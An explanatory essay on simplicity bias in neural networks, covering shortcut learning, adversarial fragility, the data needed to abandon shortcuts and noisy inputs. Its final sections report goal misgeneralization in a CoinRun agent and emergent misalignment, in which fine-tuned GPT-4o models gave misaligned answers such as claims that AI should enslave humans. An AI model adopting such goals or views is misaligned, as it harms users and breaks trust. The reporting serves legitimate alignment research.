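Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern that a model could infer. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that, for such facts, a calibrated model generates false statements at a rate close to or above the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. A model is calibrated if, for example, the statements it gives a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time. The theorem needs assumptions about how the unseen facts are distributed, but it doesn't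 assume that the model computes a typical function. A model that prefers simple functions still can't infer a birthday missing from its training data, though it can avoid the error by declining to answer.

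## Failures that the preference for simple functions causes

Suppose we train a network to tell photographs of white swans from photographs of bears. Colour gives the right answer for everything except polar bears. Shape works for polar bears too, but recognising it takes a more complicated function. A network with a strong enough preference for simple functions will learn the colour rule and ignore shape. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) use this example in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* to argue that the bias credited with making networks predict well also makes them fragile.

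### Ignoring good evidence

Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. In one of their data sets, each input has 50 coordinates, any one of which determines the label. In the first coordinate, all positive examples lie above 0.1 and all negative ones below −0.1, so one cut separates them. In each of the other 49, the two classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

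Shuffling a coordinate's values among the test examples destroys its relation to the label, so a drop in performance shows that the trained network used that coordinate. Shuffling the first coordinate reduced the networks to chance. Shuffling all 49 banded coordinates at once made no difference, and the networks still ranked every positive example above every negative one. The result was the same with 249 banded coordinates. When the first coordinate was missing from the data, the networks reached 100 percent accuracy, so they were able to learn the bands.

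The same pattern appeared with pictures that showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100 percent accuracy using only the digits, and shuffling the vehicles did not change their accuracy. Yet the vehicles were nearly as informative as the digits, since one of these networks scored 95.4 percent when trained on the vehicles alone.

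The networks described so far have perfect test scores and fail only if the simple feature stops matching the label, but the bias can also lower ordinary test accuracy. In another data set, the simple coordinate predicted the label correctly for only 95 percent of examples, while each complex coordinate predicted it correctly for all of them. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate and scored 94 to 95 percent on new examples. Their training accuracy was above 98 percent, so they must have memorised most of the examples that the simple coordinate got wrong, although any one complex coordinate would have classified them all correctly.

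This behaviour also makes networks easier to attack. To fool a classifier that averaged the evidence from all d coordinates, an attacker would need a total change proportional to √d, spread over many coordinates, but a change of about 1 is enough to fool one that uses only the simple coordinate, however large d is. Shah and colleagues looked for single perturbations that would fool a network on many inputs. In the 50-coordinate data, 99.6 percent of the perturbation fell on the simple coordinate, and in the stacked pictures 99.3 percent fell on the digits. Perturbations that fooled one type of network also fooled others, because they all relied on the same feature. Averaging several networks and training on adversarial examples both helped somewhat, but the networks still did not use the complex features.

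Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The data had one simple coordinate, one three-band coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. After a fixed number of gradient steps from small random weights, the weights on the simple coordinate were roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band coordinate.

These data sets were built to contain an easy shortcut, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues explain that earlier studies used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature", and they define the term for networks with one hidden layer. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced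 and contain no obvious shortcut, just because some groups of examples are more complex for the model than others.

### Small weights and fragile networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can choose a fragile network when a robust one exists. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient flow with either of two common loss functions. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, gradient flow heads toward a solution of a particular problem, which is to make the weights as small as possible while giving every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. (Strictly, it reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for a solution.)

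A preference for small weights is one form of simplicity bias. In a linear classifier, it puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, which makes the classifier robust. In a network with a hidden layer, the same preference can make the classifier less robust, as Vardi and colleagues show with a simple example.

A training set has 10,000 examples with 10,000 coordinates each. Example i has the value 100 in coordinate i and zeros everywhere else. Half the examples are labeled positive and half negative. Two networks that fit these data each have one hidden unit per example. In both, the output adds the units for positive examples and subtracts the units for negative ones.

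| | With thresholds | Without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What hidden unit i computes | ReLU(0.02x_i − 1) | ReLU(0.01x_i) |
| Score on each training example | 1 or −1, always correct | 1 or −1, always correct |
| Sum of squared hidden weights and constants | 10,004 | 1 |
| Change needed to reverse an answer | At least 50 | Less than 3 |

The network without thresholds misclassifies a positive example when 0.04 is added to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples. The length of this change is 0.04 × √5,000, or about 2.8. The negative units then output 0.0004 each, or 2 in total, so the score falls from 1 to −1. The same change doesn't affect the network with thresholds, because each of its units stays off until its coordinate passes 50. But a preference for small weights favours the network without thresholds.

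The theorem assumes that there are m training examples with d coordinates each, where m is less than d. It also assumes that the examples have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other, and that neither label is rare. Under these assumptions, a single perturbation of length proportional to √(d/m) reverses the trained network's answer on every example, even though another network exists that withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d. The result holds for any network width and any starting weights.

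This concerns only the training examples, and most real data sets exceed the size limit. But in experiments on random data with up to d^1.5 examples, at least 92 percent ended up with almost exactly the minimum score, and a single small perturbation reversed the answers on all of these.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs and larger training sets. Its data come from k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and each label covers a substantial share of the clusters. The paper proves that the trained network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, but that a single perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k) reverses nearly all of its answers. It also constructs a network that withstands any perturbation of length up to √d/8.

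A linear rule that adds up the evidence for every cluster also classifies these data correctly, but an attacker can change its score a little in each of k directions at once. Frei and colleagues show that the trained networks have the same weakness, even though they are nonlinear. If the clusters are tight, memorising the training data and copying the label of the nearest example would be just as accurate as the simpler linear rule and far more robust.

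The theorem matters only when inputs have very many coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates and tight, exactly perpendicular clusters, its assumptions allow at most 26 clusters. At that maximum, √(d/k) is about 20, which is more than the 12.5 that the robust network is guaranteed to withstand. With a million coordinates and the maximum number of clusters, √(d/k) is about 24, and the robust network is guaranteed to withstand 125. These values of √(d/k) leave out an unspecified constant.

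A different type of unit can remove the problem. Min and Vidal (2024) prove in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that gradient flow on clustered data finds networks that are both accurate and robust if they use polynomial ReLU units, which raise the usual ReLU output to a power. The 10,000-coordinate example suggests why. If each unit squared its output, the 5,000 contributions of 0.0004 would add up to 0.0008 instead of 2. So the same kind of training can produce fragile or robust networks, depending on the units and the data.

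### An instability that comes from network size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, proved a result that sounds more sweeping. For certain classification problems, any ReLU network of a fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable, even though some other network is both accurate and stable.

In one construction, the correct label depends on the first coordinate and alternates between 0 and 1 ever faster as that coordinate approaches zero. The second coordinate also reveals the label, because it equals δ for one class and 0 for the other, where δ can be arbitrarily small. A very small network can compute the label by dividing the second coordinate by δ, but changing that coordinate by δ then reverses the network's output.

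A stable network has to use the first coordinate instead, which requires enough units. A network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units computes at most 101 straight pieces along any line, so it can't fit thousands of alternations. The theorem requires enough data points to exceed this capacity. The size of the stable network that Bastounis and colleagues construct depends on the data. That network is guaranteed to be right only within a distance that shrinks with the fourth power of the number of data points, so doubling the data cuts the distance to a sixteenth.

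The theorem covers every network of the given size, however it was trained, so simplicity bias isn't the cause of the failure. Like the universal law of robustness, it describes what a network with too few weights can't do. With δ = 10^−6, the network must multiply its input by a million to use the clue, and the usual biases toward small weights and low frequencies might even keep training from finding this unstable solution. The network would then be inaccurate instead of unstable, which the theorem also permits.

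### How much data it takes to abandon a shortcut

With enough data, networks sometimes do give up a simple feature for a better one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when this happens by treating learning as data compression. As in Goldblum and colleagues' tests, a full description of the labels includes both a rule for predicting them and the corrections it needs. If the rule takes L bits and the corrections for N examples average D bits each, the total is

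L + N × D.

A shortcut has a smaller L but a larger D than the better rule. The better rule has the lower total, L + ND, once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D.

Suppose the better rule is always right but takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. This is how many examples it takes to justify the switch:

| Accuracy of the shortcut | Cost of corrections per example | Examples needed |
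|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 bits | About 6,200 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | About 10,700 |
| 99% | 0.081 bits | About 62,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 bits | About 440,000 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

Networks rely on a shortcut for longer when it predicts the label more accurately. The last row matches Shah and colleagues' result for features that always predict the label. For a tenth of the examples in their noisy data set, the simple coordinate predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so relying on it adds 0.1 bits of loss per example. Networks should therefore switch to the complex coordinate eventually. But switching reduces the loss by only 0.1 bits per example, while learning a complex coordinate with no shortcut available reduces it by a full bit, so switching could take about ten times as much data. Shah and colleagues checked only that their networks had enough data to learn the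 complex coordinate when no shortcut was available.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea on networks that had to classify pictures of digits as smaller or greater than 5. Each digit also had a colour that partly matched the label. Some experiments added a watermark, drawn from a set of arbitrary patterns that a network would have to memorise. As the amount of data increased, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape in one set-up, and from shape to watermarks in the other. Across all the variations they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

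More data can therefore make a network less reliable. In the watermark set-up, networks relied most on shape with a medium amount of data. Up to that point, the preference for simple functions had kept them from relying on the watermarks. With more data, they learned the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better but would mislead them if new pictures used the watermarks differently.

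The agreement is less surprising than the correlation suggests, because Marty and colleagues estimated L by measuring how quickly a network learned each feature on its own, so a "simple" rule here means one that networks learn from few examples. Still, it is useful to predict from separate measurements of two features which one a network will rely on. The theory also assumes that a network uses one feature at a time, whereas the real networks shifted gradually from one to the other.

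### When noise makes the wrong function simpler

Sometimes the simplest good rule for the training data is wrong because the training inputs contain errors. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only if two random bits are both 1, and each bit has a 30 percent chance of being recorded wrongly. Even when both recorded bits are 1, the chance that both true bits are 1 is only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so the best prediction from the recorded bits is always "no". A model that learned this rule perfectly would give a wrong answer when given two accurate bits that are both 1.

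*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of simplification is typical. A random function of 100 bits has an average sensitivity of about 50, meaning that on average about 50 of the 100 possible single-bit flips change its output. The paper's formula for large numbers of bits gives the best predictor an average sensitivity of only about 43 if noise flips 10 percent of the input bits, and about 24 if it flips 30 percent.

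Transformers trained on 3,200 random functions, each depending on five to eight bits, came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs. On clean inputs, they did worse the more the noise had simplified the best predictor. They did much better on parity and on majority votes among an odd number of bits, which are unusual because the best predictor for noisy inputs is the original function.

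These failures would happen even without a simplicity bias, because the simpler rule fits the noisy data better. To isolate the bias, Peters and colleagues chose a correct function that was almost as accurate on noisy inputs as a much less sensitive alternative. The transformers still learned the alternative. When the researchers changed the training objective to also reward sensitivity, the transformers learned the correct function, which is good evidence that the bias had caused the error. But this worked only if the reward was about the right strength, and it failed when the alternative was much more accurate on the noisy data. LSTMs also failed, but by memorising their training data.

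*Sometimes less is more*, from October 2026, tested networks on parities with errors in the labels instead of the inputs. Each parity depended on about half of the bits, and the network had to discover which ones. Small transformers coped better with wrong labels than fully connected networks did, but had more trouble as the parities got longer. In one experiment, each input contained five short parities that matched the label 60 percent of the time and one longer parity that always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network generally failed to use the reliable parity once it had ten or more bits. Unlimited new examples helped the fully connected networks but often made the transformers worse.

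The transformers did poorly partly because they trained slowly. With 80,000 correctly labeled examples of an 18-bit parity, a transformer did no better than chance on its training data after 10,000 steps, but predicted new cases perfectly after 100,000. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected networks and used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

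### Tasks that need irregular functions

If simplicity bias suits some tasks better than others, adjusting it should help most on the tasks it suits worst. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* reports an experiment that learned the units' nonlinear function from data. An outer loop repeatedly adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out examples, while an inner loop trained new networks that used it.

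Learned activation functions barely improved image classification. When the search started from ReLU, it produced a function very close to GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is already popular. But when the networks had to output the class as a number instead of choosing among ten options, the learned functions clearly helped, and the networks that computed more complex functions were more accurate. Both tasks used the same images and correct answers, so whether the simplicity bias is suitable depends on how we pose the problem as well as on the data.

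The experiment also covered 16 tabular data sets, a kind of data on which neural networks often do worse than decision trees. In a table, a small change such as moving from Friday to Saturday can change the right answer abruptly. Ordinary ReLU networks usually did worse than the trees, and learned units closed the gap. But the learned units changed more than the simplicity of the functions. On one set of house-number images, networks with ReLU and networks with learned units differed in accuracy even when their functions were equally complex.

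### Learning the wrong goal

A shortcut can also determine what an AI system tries to do. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities but was using them to pursue the wrong goal.

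Fetching the coin and running to the end earned the same reward in training, so the agent's choice between them depended on its biases. Running right seems simpler because it doesn't require recognising a coin, but the experiment didn't measure the complexity of either rule.

The compression account explains why moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels largely fixed the problem. As long as the two rules always agree, running right never fails, and extra levels of the same kind make no difference. If the coin is elsewhere in 2 percent of 100,000 levels, the shortcut fails in 2,000 of them, which may be enough to outweigh the added complexity of the other rule. This remedy works only if the developers realise which two rules they need to separate.

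### Broad effects of narrow training

Language models can also learn something more general than their trainers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for or been told about. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. This broader misbehaviour did not appear when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

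*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) investigates why fine-tuning on narrow harmful data can make a model misaligned in general. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which could in principle have taught them to give bad advice only about medicine. The models became misaligned in general unless the researchers added a penalty for changing the models' behaviour on other subjects. The general solution achieved a lower loss than the narrow one for the same size of change to the weights, and random changes to the weights disrupted it less.

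This is what we would expect if the preference for simple functions disfavours exceptions. "Give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". Which rule is shorter also depends on what the model already knows. The security-class result suggests that GPT-4o already distinguished harmful intentions from harmless ones, and that fine-tuning could therefore change its behaviour in general by slightly adjusting something it had learned earlier.

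Experience at Anthropic suggests that training a model to behave well in a few situations often doesn't make it behave well in many others, as it should if general solutions were always easier to learn. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

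The two findings are compatible if training tends to make the smallest change that fits the new data. A model that already behaves well in most conversations may need only a local correction, while a general change may be smaller for a model whose training examples all require harmful answers. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known. To predict how broadly a model will generalize from particular training data, developers would need to know in advance which change is smaller for that model.
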